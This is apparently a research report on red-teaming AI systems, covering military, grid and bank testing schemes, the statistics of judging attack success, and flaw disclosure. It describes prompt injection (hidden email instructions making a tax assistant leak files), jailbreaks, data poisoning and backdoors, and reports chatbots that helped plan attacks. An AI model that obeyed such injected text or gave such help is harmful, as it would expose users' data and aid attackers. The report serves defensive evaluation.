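A bank, a power company and an army might use the same model, with identical weights, but each would still need to test it again. The model would receive different information, control different equipment and work with different people in each place. Some of its mistakes would also be much harder to undo than a wrong refund sent by a tax office's assistant, which the office can usually correct later.

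| | Bank | Grid operator | Army |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Answers customers and makes payments | Advises which power lines to switch off | Plans routes for supply trucks from drone pictures |
| What an attacker can alter | Messages from customers | Sensor readings | What the drone's camera sees |
| Who might catch a mistake | Fraud staff, often after the payment | An engineer with a few minutes to decide | A driver, possibly under fire |
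| A bad failure | Stolen money | A blackout | An ambush |

The developer's testers can't reproduce all of this before release. They also look mostly for forbidden answers, but in a control room, the dangerous answer may be an ordinary-looking recommendation to switch off the wrong power line.

### Attacking military vehicles and drones

DARPA created its SABER programme to find out how badly an enemy could disrupt the AI in self-driving military vehicles and drones. Researchers have fooled such systems many times, but according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), mostly in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could see the AI's inner workings. An enemy in the field may have neither advantage. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, also thinks testers concentrate too much on the model. He told SIGNAL Media, in *DOD Agency Propelling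 the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, that an enemy could instead tamper with the surroundings, the sensors, the data or the links between them.

Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, hypothesises that a red team with the latest tools can assess battlefield AI systems more effectively than a team without them. The tools cover four kinds of attack: physical objects that confuse a camera, data designed to fool the model, hacking, and electronic warfare such as jamming. Bastian says nobody has yet combined all four.

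The plan lasts 24 months. After four months of preparation, the red team spends nine months attacking a self-driving ground vehicle and nine attacking a drone, which leaves two months to write up the lessons. Companies develop the attacks, and a government team that includes military operators carries them out. The vehicle's team tries to get it across rough ground as fast as possible while the red team tries to slow it down. In the drone tests, the red team tries to make a reconnaissance or strike mission fail.

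Each nine-month exercise has four experiments, at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) adds that each experiment will last at least seven days. The organisers will vary the red team's access from white-box down to "hidden-box", where the team presumably can't send the model a question. This is useful because it could show how much an enemy would gain by stealing information about the system before attacking.

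Bastian scores the red team with a formula:

R = 1 / (θₚP + θₜT + θ꜀C)

P is the share of its normal performance that the vehicle keeps under attack. If it usually averages 20 km/h and the attack cuts this to 10, P is 0.5. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, converted to a common scale, and the three θs are weights that add up to one. A higher R means a more effective red team. The first experiment sets a baseline, which the team should beat by 10%, 20% and 40% in the next three.

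The red team could reach the formula's 40% target without slowing the vehicle any further. If the three weights are equal, and in the first experiment the vehicle keeps 90% of its speed while time and cost both stand at 1, the red team would only have to cut its time and cost by 41%. Cheap attacks matter, since an enemy can use more of them, but an army deciding whether to trust the vehicle needs to see the three figures separately. The drone version also needs correcting. Bastian's slides calculate P from the mission failure rate under attack, so a more successful attack would lower the red team's score. The formula works only with the mission success rate under attack.

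Even a large improvement wouldn't clearly confirm the hypothesis. DARPA expects the companies to bring little or nothing to the first experiment, so the baseline shows roughly what a team can do without the new tools. By the fourth experiment, however, the team will also have had eight months to learn the vehicle. A second team with the same practice and only the old tools would separate the two effects, but Bastian's plan doesn't include one.

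SABER's rules also exclude language models and cover only discriminative AI, which recognises or classifies things, such as a rock in the vehicle's path. The red team may hack the vehicle to reach its AI, but an ordinary cyberattack that disables the vehicle doesn't count, even though an enemy with that access might simply switch the vehicle off. The red team will share its findings with the vehicle's team, but making the vehicle more robust is outside the programme.

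DARPA doesn't appear to have published any results by late 2026, which is unsurprising given the schedule. In February, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company that will develop physical attacks, announced a two-year, $4 million contract. If the 24 months began between those announcements, the ground-vehicle exercise will end between March and June 2027. The public may not learn much even then, because the experiments are open only to people with a Secret clearance or higher, and participants need DARPA's approval to publish.

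### Models on the power grid

SABER's organisers bring the red team to the equipment, whereas the Energy Department asks companies to bring their models to a laboratory. In April 2026 its cybersecurity office and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched the Mjölnir AI Testbed, for models that help plan, operate and manage the grid. *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026) says the intended users include electric utilities, grid operators, technology vendors, AI companies, national laboratories and research institutions.

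A user uploads a model and chooses from a range of attacks. The results show how likely the model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely, how likely it is to reveal sensitive data, and how it performs when something has failed or an attacker has compromised it. Users can also see how much more robust one model is than another. For example, a utility might be choosing between two models that forecast electricity demand. The first is wrong by 3% on an ordinary day and 4% under attack, and the second is wrong by 2% on an ordinary day and 15% under attack. If the utility looked only at ordinary accuracy, it would buy the second model, which is much less robust.

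Testing requires the model file, which a utility doesn't have if it rents the model over the internet. The vendor would have to submit it instead, and a vendor with a fragile model has little reason to volunteer. Utilities could solve this by asking for Mjölnir results before they buy.

Stormbreaker, Mjölnir's successor for language models and agents, followed in July. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026), a test's outcome depends on the model, its standing instructions, the user's prompts, its guidance for particular skills, its tools and its environment. An ordinary benchmark changes only the model, so it can fail to predict how the system will behave in a real control room.

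Stormbreaker offers two testing methods. In "configuration transfer", the tester changes one or more components and measures the effect. For example, the tester might let an agent that reads alarms also reset equipment, and change nothing else. In "limit discovery", the tester makes a scenario harder until the model fails, perhaps by feeding it one false sensor reading, then five, then fifty. An operator who knows that the agent can handle five false readings but not fifty can decide when an engineer has to take over. Operators can also use the testbed to measure how much a model would help someone attack the grid. Neither of the department's announcements includes any model's scores.

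NLR, a national laboratory, red-teams AI tools that detect attacks on groups of small power sources, such as rooftop solar panels. It does this on its cyber range, a simulated network built for practising attacks. According to NLR's *Security of Artificial Intelligence*, the project also includes a hardware-in-the-loop testbed, which links physical devices to a simulation. This lets researchers check whether real equipment responds differently from a simulation. The check matters here because an attacker who fooled the AI could hide a real attack, or raise false alarms until engineers disconnected healthy equipment.

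### How regulators test banks

British regulators have overseen realistic test attacks on banks for more than a decade. The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST Thematic* (2024) marked the tenth anniversary of CBEST, a form of threat-led penetration testing in which testers imitate the criminals and hostile states most likely to attack a particular firm. Testers work on the live systems that handle customers' money, because a copy might lack the forgotten server or careless employee that lets an attacker in.

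The European Central Bank (ECB) describes the EU's version, TIBER-EU, in its *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025). A small control team inside the bank being tested manages the test, and nobody else there knows about it, including the staff who defend its computers. The bank hires one company to gather intelligence and normally another to attack it. A test manager from the authority approves the main steps and can refuse to recognise the test if the bank breaks the rules.

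1. **Scoping.** The bank has up to six months to hire the companies and list its critical functions, such as processing payments. It sets at least one "flag" for each system, meaning something the attackers must try to reach or alter, and its board approves the list.
2. **Threat intelligence.** Over four to six weeks, the intelligence company works out who might attack the bank and what they could find out about it. The bank chooses at least three scenarios, which must between them threaten the availability, accuracy and secrecy of its data. One, called "scenario-X", may use methods that no known attacker has tried.
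3. **Attack.** After two or three weeks of planning, the red team attacks for at least 12 weeks. If it gets stuck, the control team can give it a "leg-up", such as an ordinary employee's account, and record that it did so.
4. **Joint replay.** The attackers and defenders each write a report, then go through the attack together step by step. They also discuss what the attackers could have done with more time. All this has to happen within ten weeks.
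5. **Repair plan.** The authority assesses both reports, and the bank then has eight weeks to write a plan. It gives the cause of each weakness, the repair, who is responsible, and the risk of leaving things as they are.
6. **Attestation.** The authority certifies that the bank followed the rules. There is no pass or fail, so the certificate doesn't mean that the bank is secure, but it saves the bank from repeating the test for authorities in other EU countries.

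A bank that used all the time allowed for a test would need 62 to 65 weeks, plus the time the authority spent on the reports. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required many institutions to have such tests. The largest banks must have one at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025), although the European Central Bank may change the interval (ECB, 2025).

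Like GAO's chatbot test, a TIBER-EU test comes without warning, but the bank's defenders get a full account of the attack at the end.

### What the attackers keep finding

Regulators used to share CBEST results only with participating firms, but in 2023 they began publishing a summary, according to Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023). The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests, in which the attackers used 469 successful tactics, an average of 36 per test.

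Most of the weaknesses were ordinary. Firms had left software unpatched, chosen weak passwords or given too many people access to sensitive systems. Some employees kept passwords in spreadsheets, and some helpdesks didn't check who was calling. Monitoring systems missed the early stages of attacks. Once inside, attackers could move around easily because firms hadn't separated their important systems from the rest of the network. The most common scenarios involved a compromised supplier, a deceived employee or a malicious insider.

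The firms had also rated their own handling of threat intelligence, and on average they exceeded their targets in all four areas. This doesn't contradict the test results, since a firm can know about attackers and still fail to stop them, but it does suggest that self-assessment is a poor substitute for a test attack.

Regulators keep finding the same weaknesses in banks' cyber defences. FIN.'s *Regulators publish cyber findings for 2024* reports continued gaps in basic defences, and American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* quotes the regulators saying much the same. That is discouraging after ten years. But the regulators don't say how many firms had each weakness, and they may test different firms each year, so outsiders can't tell whether banks are improving. A programme for AI developers should publish those counts from the start, with the names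 removed.

The list is also useful to sponsors of AI red-teaming, because AI developers have passwords, helpdesks and suppliers too. Some of the financial firms hadn't properly separated the systems where engineers build software from those customers use. At an AI developer, the same mistake might let someone with a researcher's account alter the model the public uses. A sponsor could start by testing the helpdesk, which would be inexpensive.

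The Bank of England also wants firms to change testers between tests, because testing companies use different methods. This would suit AI as well, because a developer could easily get used to the habits of one institute's red team.

Neither scheme seems to have a separate method for testing AI. The Bank of England discusses AI as a source of new exposure and a tool for attackers, and TIBER-EU's six steps don't mention AI. A test could still include a bank's fraud model if a critical function relied on it. Testers could easily start with a scenario-X in which a customer's message carries hidden instructions to the bank's AI assistant, since this needs no change to the rules.

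### Which steps would work for AI developers

TIBER-EU would work well for testing an AI developer's offices, staff and computers, which are like those of an ordinary company, but less well for testing its model.

| Step | The developer's staff and computers | The model |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Works: a flag could be a file of weights | Harder: a general-purpose model has no fixed list of functions |
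| Threat intelligence | Works, with help from intelligence agencies | Little history of attacks to draw on |
| Attack | Works, except on a live training run | Works on a copy or a released product |
| Joint replay | Works | Works if testers keep every prompt and setting, and repeat each attack several times |
| Repair plan | Works: security staff know how to fix most flaws | Works for filters, but there is no reliable cure for a backdoor |
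| Attestation | Needs an authority to sign it | Out of date after the next update |

Leg-ups would help to combine the break-in and the attack on the model, which Banerjee and Aarne assign to separate teams. In TIBER-EU a single team attempts the whole attack, and the record shows where it needed a leg-up. If the team reached the training data only because the control team gave it an engineer's account, the developer would know that its outer defences had held but its inner ones had failed.

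Leg-ups also compensate for methods that testers are not allowed to use. The ECB forbids them to bribe or threaten employees, but a hostile state might do either to obtain a developer's weights. Giving the red team an engineer's account shows what an attacker could do with an engineer's help, but not how easy it would be to get that help.

Attacking live systems is riskier for an AI developer than for a bank. Banks check that they can restore their systems from backups before a test begins, whereas a developer that restored an old checkpoint after a mistake would lose all the training done since. The red team could attack the real staff accounts and access controls, stop as soon as it was able to change the training data, and make the change on a copy.

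A bigger difference is that banks change more slowly than AI models. A bank will still be processing payments in mostly the same way in three years, so a test every three years remains useful for a while. A developer that released three major models a year would release nine between tests. It would make sense to split the work into a long secret attack on the company every year or two, much like a TIBER-EU test, and a short test of each new model.

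The biggest obstacle to testing AI developers this way is legal. A large European bank can't refuse the test, and its supervisor can follow up on the repair plan, but American developers can decline even a 30-day review. The European Commission can demand access to a model, but that is much less than a secret 12-week attack on the company. Testing could start without a supervisor, since authorities can also run TIBER-EU tests with volunteers, but nobody could then make the developer carry out its repair plan.

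Financial regulators may already have another way to test AI developers' systems. TIBER-EU tests can include a bank's outside suppliers, and the ECB recommends that banks write permission for this into their contracts. If a bank relied on a developer's model to approve payments, the red team could attack the developer's service. Hundreds of banks might use the same model, and the developer couldn't host a separate test for each, but the framework allows joint tests of several institutions and a supplier they share. The developer could still refuse to sign such a contract, and a small bank would have little power to insist. Even a large bank would get permission to test only the service it buys, which probably wouldn't include the data or computers used to train the next model.

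## Reading the results: how much a red-team test shows

In any red-team test, a success is stronger evidence than a failure. If testers get a chatbot to write a workable plan for a bomb, the chatbot can write one, however often it refused before. If they fail, another attempt might still have worked. CSET therefore recommends treating a result as a snapshot of what can happen under specific conditions, and never as an assurance of safety.

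One success doesn't show how often an attack works, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent worked about half the time. If testers ran such an attack 20 times and it worked 10 times, the true rate could plausibly be from 27% to 73%. With 50 successes in 100 runs, the range would shrink to 40% to 60%.

### What a run of failures shows

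Suppose every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and no attempt affects another. The chance that n attempts all fail is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest plausible success rate after n failures, statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for p. For more than about 30 attempts, the answer is close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three.

| Failed attempts | Highest plausible success rate | Successes at that rate in a million attempts |
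|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

If 300 attempted attacks all fail, testers can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%. That may not be low enough. An attack that works 0.01% of the time has a 97% chance (0.9999³⁰⁰) of failing in all 300 attempts. If the public then made a million attempts, about 100 would succeed.

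Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that didn't appear in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that it also applies to subgroups of patients, such as one age group. If a red team makes 300 attempts spread evenly over ten languages and all of them fail, it has made only 30 in each language, so it can't rule out a success rate of nearly 10% in any one of them.

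When a trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. The question matters even more in red-teaming, because the rule gives the same result for 300 clumsy attempts as for 300 ingenious ones. FAR.AI's 1,000 failed attacks on Claude Fable 5, for instance, were random combinations of known techniques, so the rule fits well. Probably fewer than 0.3% of the combinations in that collection would work, but the figure doesn't cover new techniques.

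### Four successes in four tests

In GAO's covert test, by contrast, all four chatbots helped to plan an attack. If the four were a random sample from a large group of chatbots, and a share p of that group would give such help, the chance of all four helping would be p⁴. Setting this to 5% gives p = 47%. GAO could then have been 95% confident only that at least 47% of the group would help, even though all four it tested did.

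GAO can't claim even this much, because it chose its chatbots from the most popular ones. Less popular chatbots may have better or worse safeguards, and no formula can correct for leaving them out.

A reader who cares only about these four products doesn't need a random sample, but will want to know how often each would fail if tested again. GAO tested each product once, and one failure in one test gives a lower bound of only 5% on the failure rate. Its report is therefore good evidence that all four products have the problem, but it tells the reader almost nothing about how common the problem is in any of them.

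### Why human attempts aren't independent

These formulas assume that one attempt doesn't affect the next, which is rarely true of human testers. A tester whose jailbreak fails will usually reword it, and the new version may well fail for the same reason. If ten testers each try 30 variations of their own idea, they have made 300 attempts but tried only ten ideas. In the extreme case, where all the variations of an idea succeed or fail together, the highest plausible success rate for a new idea is 26% instead of 1%.

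Learning can also help the attacker. Someone who notices that a model discusses the history of chemical weapons freely may disguise the next request as a history question, so the chance of success rises as the work goes on. Once an attack works reliably, the attacker and anyone who reads about it can repeat it. The success rate may jump from almost zero to almost 100% in an afternoon, and the average over the whole exercise then doesn't reflect the rate before or after the jump.

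Testers also choose where to attack. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed six exercises from the early years of chatbots and found that testers with little time sometimes kept returning to a topic where harmful answers were easy to get. Topics that needed more complex attacks may have gone untested.

Automated runs can also affect one another, as they did in UK AISI's July 2026 incident, but organisers can prevent this by resetting the system between runs. With human testers, they can have people work separately at first and count distinct ideas as well as attempts. To judge the threat from a determined attacker, it is usually better to measure the hours of work before the first success, as UK AISI does for universal jailbreaks.

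### Forecasting rare failures

Testers can learn more from a small test by measuring how close each failed prompt came to working. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that a prompt would get a forbidden answer if somebody sent it many times. If n prompts have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance that at least one succeeds when somebody sends each of them once is:

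1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If each of 10,000 prompts has an independent 0.01% chance of getting a harmful answer from a model, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%, although a tester who tried only one of them would almost certainly see a refusal.

A few unusually effective prompts often account for much of the risk. One forecasting method takes the ten highest probabilities of a harmful response from a small test, converts them to a scale on which they should fall roughly on a straight line, and extends the line to a much larger number of prompts. Researchers tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases.

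A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. Such a forecast is still more useful than a report that 900 prompts failed. The bigger limitation is that the method assumes real attackers will draw prompts from the same pool as the testers and won't learn from refusals, so it suits forecasts of what thousands of casual users will stumble on but is less reliable for forecasting what one persistent expert will find.

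In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate the rates of much rarer failures. They note that finding an input that makes a model fail doesn't establish how often the model fails. They alter the weights of a copy of the model until the failure becomes common, then correct for the alteration. For example, if the altered copy fails in 10% of runs, and each failing answer is a million times as likely as in the original, the original's failure rate is 10% divided by a million, or one in ten million.

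For one set of events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as running the original model repeatedly. But it was tested only on models with up to about 2.6 billion parameters, and on events whose true probability could be checked. Nobody has shown that it can estimate how likely a frontier agent is to delete a company's files. A public tester would also need permission to alter the model's weights, which few developers give.

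### Estimating what nobody found

A sponsor will also want to know how many flaws the red team missed. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count animals, and a sponsor can borrow their solution by hiring two teams that work separately. Suppose the first team finds 30 flaws and the second finds 24, of which 12 are also on the first team's list. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it found 40% of all the flaws, its 24 imply a total of 60:

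total ≈ (30 × 24) / 12 = 60

Together the teams have found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different flaws, so about 18 remain.

The estimated total depends heavily on the overlap. It would be 90 with 8 flaws in common and 45 with 16. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains that the method needs separate counts of what only the first inspector found, what only the second found, and what both found. Somebody also has to decide when two jailbreaks are the same flaw. If they treat two differently worded jailbreaks as one, the overlap grows and the estimate falls.

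The estimate of 60 is probably too low, because some flaws are much easier to find than others. Suppose the product really has 25 easy flaws and 100 hard ones:

| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the product | 25 | 100 | 125 |
| Found by the first team | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Found by the second team | 14 | 10 | 24 |
| Expected overlap | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Found by neither | 2 | 81 | 83 |

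The teams' totals are the same as before, but 83 flaws remain instead of 18. Both teams found most of the easy flaws, and this large overlap made them look more thorough than they were.

The estimate can also be too high. If one team looks for jailbreaks and the other tries to break into the network, they will find few of the same flaws, even if each finds nearly every flaw in its own area. A sponsor should therefore give both teams the same target. If the teams also use similar methods, it's safer to read the estimate as a minimum.

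The number of remaining flaws is a poor guide to the danger, because ten flaws in an obscure menu may affect fewer people than one on the login page. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, propose dividing the number of flaws that appear in exactly one report by the total number of reports. This estimates the chance that the next report will describe a new flaw. If testers of a tax assistant send in 400 reports, and six flaws appear only once, the estimated chance is 6/400, or 1.5%. The chance that each user encounters an undiscovered flaw would be lower, because many users may never meet a flaw or file a report.

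This figure, which the paper calls an upper bound, is one only on average. In the paper's simulation of 20 equally common flaws, the estimate from 25 reports matched or exceeded the true figure in only 53% of runs. Statisticians have long studied the formula, but the paper tests this new use of it only on simulated data.

The method needs reports from ordinary use, where common flaws appear repeatedly. A bounty that pays only for the first report of a flaw discourages duplicate reports, and people seeking bounties don't use a model the way taxpayers with questions do. The method therefore works better for wrong tax advice than for deliberate attacks.

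### Comparing attack success rates

A developer may advertise that attacks succeed 5% of the time on its new model and 40% of the time on a competitor's. The comparison means little unless both sets of attackers had the same budget and definition of success.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study of two ways to jailbreak Llama 2, an older model from Meta. The newer method had a success rate of 89% and the older one 31%. But the newer method produced 392 answers to each forbidden request, and software picked the most promising one for grading, while the older method produced only one answer. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time.

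| Chance of success per attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 100 attempts | Within 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 32% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 98% |
| 3.3% | 29% | 97% | Over 99.9% |

The last row uses the average success rate from the 2025 competition on AI agents. A company could truthfully report the same performance as 3.3% or 97%.

Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, without any jailbreak and with the model's randomness turned up. For 83% of the requests, the grader judged at least one answer harmful. An earlier study tried 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, with about 50 attempts per request, and the best method scored 88%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different graders, but it suggests that some elaborate jailbreaks work little better than repeating the request.

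Many of the 160 requests weren't harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that OpenAI's policy clearly prohibited answering one of the ten requests about political activities and clearly allowed answering two, while the other seven were borderline. The study still counted any answer to the two allowed requests as a successful attack.

A one-attempt test and a 392-attempt test are both valid, but their results don't belong in the same ranking. The first might represent a curious teenager, and the second a criminal with a script and several accounts. A fair comparison uses the same requests, number of attempts, access, model settings and grading rule for every model. If the attackers are human, they also need similar skill and working hours.

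### When the grader is wrong

Nobody can read 100,000 answers, so testers often have another AI model decide which attacks succeeded. This grader will miss some successes and wrongly count some failures. If the true success rate is α, and the grader recognises a share t of the successes but also flags a share f of the failures, the measured rate will on average be:

measured rate = tα + f(1 − α)

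Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that both have a true success rate of 50%. The grader is right about 80% of the answers from each model, but its mistakes are of different kinds:

| | Successes recognised (t) | Failures wrongly flagged (f) | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| Second model | 90% | 30% | 60% |

A buyer would conclude that the first model was safer, although the only difference is how the grader scores its answers. A tester therefore needs to report more than the grader's 80% accuracy.

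Wrongly flagged answers distort the measured success rate most when real successes are rare. Suppose 1% of attacks work, and the grader correctly flags 90% of the successes but also flags 5% of the failures as successes. The measured rate would be 5.9%, and about 85% of the reported successes would be false.

Some of these mistakes are predictable. In one study, graders often misjudged a type of safe answer that only Claude 2.1 gave. Other graders have flagged nonsense, or answers containing only an end-of-text marker. Jailbreaks that add strings of random characters may produce more nonsense answers, which would inflate their measured success rates. Measured success rates also tend to fall as answers get longer, possibly because graders make different mistakes on long answers.

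To correct the results, people should grade a random sample of answers from each model and each type of attack without seeing the AI's verdict. They can then estimate t and f and work backwards:

α = (measured rate − f) / (t − f)

For the second model, this gives (60% − 30%) / (90% − 30%) = 50%. The sample has to include answers that the AI marked as harmless, because otherwise nobody would know how many successes it missed. In tests about weapons, the people grading the sample also need to be specialists.

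Human graders disagree too, especially about harms that are a matter of opinion. Feffer and colleagues classified 104 papers on red-teaming and related methods and found that 69 dealt only with risks that people define differently, such as hate speech. For such risks, testers should have at least two people grade each sampled answer independently and report how often the graders agreed.

### Three criticisms of red-teaming as evidence

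Feffer and colleagues say that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them much safer. All six exercises they reviewed found problems, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. Only half published specific examples, and it was often hard to tell whether the developer had fixed the problems. An internal team may be reluctant to recommend blocking a release, while an outside team usually has no power to block one.

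The critics' own findings partly rebut the charge that red-teaming is theatre. In every case, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Releasing a model after repairs can also be a reasonable decision. In 2025, work by CAISI and UK AISI led OpenAI and Anthropic to repair serious flaws and, in one case, to redesign a set of safeguards. But the criticism still applies when a developer announces that it has red-teamed a model and gives no details, and such an announcement deserves almost no weight.

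Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teams concentrate on flaws in the model and neglect the people, software and institutions around it. They want red teams to start before the system is built, by asking whether the project needs AI at all, and to continue until the system is retired. At a tax office, such a red team might check whether staff review the assistant's refund decisions or simply approve them all.

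Some red teams already test more than the model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel et al., 2025), which draws on Microsoft's attacks on more than 100 products, describes red-teaming as imitating real attacks on complete systems. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent also depended on flaws in the product around the model. But most figures that developers publish still describe a model's answers to prompts, so the criticism is right that a good score proves little.

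A team that is free to question any part of a project can't easily tell when it has finished, and another team would struggle to repeat its work. Majumdar and colleagues also concede that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer to AI, and that the tools for their approach still need developing. It seems best to keep the narrow tests, which are easier to repeat, and add a smaller number of tests of the whole system in use.

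The CSET workshop criticised red-teaming for its inconsistent methods. Two companies can both claim to have red-teamed a model for safety after choosing different testers and looking for different harms. CSET would like to say that one system had a better red-team test than another, but currently can't.

Inconsistency is a serious problem when ranking models but a smaller one when looking for flaws. Chouldechova and colleagues make the same distinction, and exempt exercises that only try to show that a problem exists. Complete standardisation would make red-teaming worse, because developers would learn the test and attackers wouldn't limit themselves to it. A sponsor could instead have testers spend perhaps a third of their time on a fixed set of attacks for comparing models, and let them improvise for the rest.

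One way CSET proposes to improve measurement is to count how many characters or words testers have to change in a prompt to defeat a new version's safeguards. This is easy to calculate, but counting the hours an expert spends would be more informative, because a long jailbreak may be simple to copy from a website while a three-word change may take an expert a week to discover.

### What a report must state

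Feffer and colleagues suggest four minimum requirements: the resources the exercise used, whether it met goals set beforehand, what the developer did about the findings, and any other evaluations of the same system. These are sensible, but they wouldn't let a reader do most of the calculations above. A report should state at least the following:

1. The exact version, settings and safeguards of the product, and the dates of the test.
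2. Which attacker the team was imitating, and what access it had.
3. What counted as a success, in words that the testers wrote down before they started.
4. How the testers chose their targets and requests, and which important areas they left out.
5. The number of testers, hours, attempts and different ideas, along with the cost of any computing.
6. The number of successes as well as the percentage, and how many attempts the testers allowed for each request.
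7. Who or what graded the answers, and how often the grader was wrong for each model and type of attack.
8. How often the most serious attacks worked when the testers repeated them.
9. What the developer repaired, and whether anyone attacked the repaired version.
10. Who paid for the test, who could change the report, and what they removed from it.

Testers can publish a summary of how they ran a test and what they found even when they have to keep their prompts secret, because almost none of it would help an attacker. A useful summary might read: "Six testers spent 240 hours attacking the 3 March version through ordinary accounts, with all filters on. They tried 45 different approaches to ten requests about nerve agents, and two of the approaches each worked on at least eight of the requests. Two chemists graded every answer. Nobody tested images or any language except English."

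## Reporting findings, repairing flaws and judging value

Once testers have graded their results, somebody has to fix the flaws. Suppose a government tester finds that hidden instructions in an email can make the tax office's assistant send one taxpayer's file to another. The assistant runs on a model that hundreds of other organisations use, and competing models may have the same weakness. For a flaw this serious, a sponsor could set the following deadlines:

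| Step | Who is responsible | Days after discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Private report to the developer | Tester | 1 |
| Reproduction | Developer | 3 |
| Severity grade | Tester and developer, with a named official to settle disputes | 5 |
| Warning to other developers | Sponsor | 7 |
| Repair | Developer | 30 |
| Retest | Tester | 40 |
| Public notice | Sponsor | 90, even if the flaw is still open |

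### Where findings stall

A report can get stuck on the first day if it goes to a general support address, or if the programme is classified and nobody who could fix the flaw has clearance to read about it. Both sides should therefore name a contact before the test begins.

Engineers can fail to reproduce a real flaw because models answer the same prompt differently each time. If the attack on the assistant works 30% of the time, an engineer who tries it three times has a 34% chance of seeing it fail every time, and might then close the report. With ten tries, the chance falls to about 3%. The tester can help by sending the exact model version, the settings, the full conversation and the measured success rate.

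A flaw's severity depends on where customers use the model, which the tester may not know. The same attack might reveal a film's plot in one product and expose a tax return in another, so customers such as the tax office should have a say in the severity rating. The rating should also be easy to raise later, since people at first dismissed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent as useless to an attacker.

Engineers have to divide their time between repairs and product launches, and a crude repair may make the assistant reject ordinary emails. Until the developer has finished the repair, the tax office can stop the assistant from attaching files to emails.

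The original tester should do the retest, using both the original attack and variations on it. By then the contract may have ended or the tester may have lost access, so the sponsor should reserve money and access for the retest at the start. UK AISI couldn't verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards, which shows how easily a programme can miss this step.

Warning other developers is probably the weakest step, because no one is clearly responsible for it. The developer that received the report has little reason to help its competitors, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent the tester from telling them. Yet in the 2025 competition on AI agents, attacks that worked on one model often worked on others. The sponsor should test the attack on other public models within days and privately warn the developers of any that are vulnerable. Waiting for the first developer's repair on day 30 would delay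 that warning by 23 days.

Banerjee and Aarne want the Department of Homeland Security to set up an information-sharing centre for frontier developers, data-centre operators and national security agencies. Companies would share incident reports and new attack methods, while agencies would share warnings about current operations and who is behind them. The White House AI Action Plan also proposed such a centre, but only for critical infrastructure companies that use AI. The tax assistant's flaw concerns both developers, who have to repair their models, and users, who have to limit what their assistants can do in the meantime.

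Executive Order 14409 created a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, according to ANSI's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026). The clearinghouse could carry warnings about flaws in the software around a model. It is less clear whether it would accept reports of jailbreaks, because a jailbreak may have no faulty line of code to patch.

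A backdoor needs different treatment at the last step, because publishing the trigger would let anyone use it and the developer has no reliable repair. The sponsor should tell customers to stop using the affected version and keep the trigger secret while copies remain in use.

### Inviting the public to report flaws

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and UK AISI have published joint advice on programmes that invite outsiders to report ways around a model's safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that, in a blog post, the two bodies broadly welcomed new bounty programmes from OpenAI and Anthropic. They hoped these would keep safeguards effective after release, encourage responsible disclosure and give security researchers practice.

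They advise developers to define the scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success. Developers should also do an internal review and deal with the weaknesses it finds before inviting anyone else. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique IDs and tools for copying and sharing them. The developer also needs good basic security before starting.

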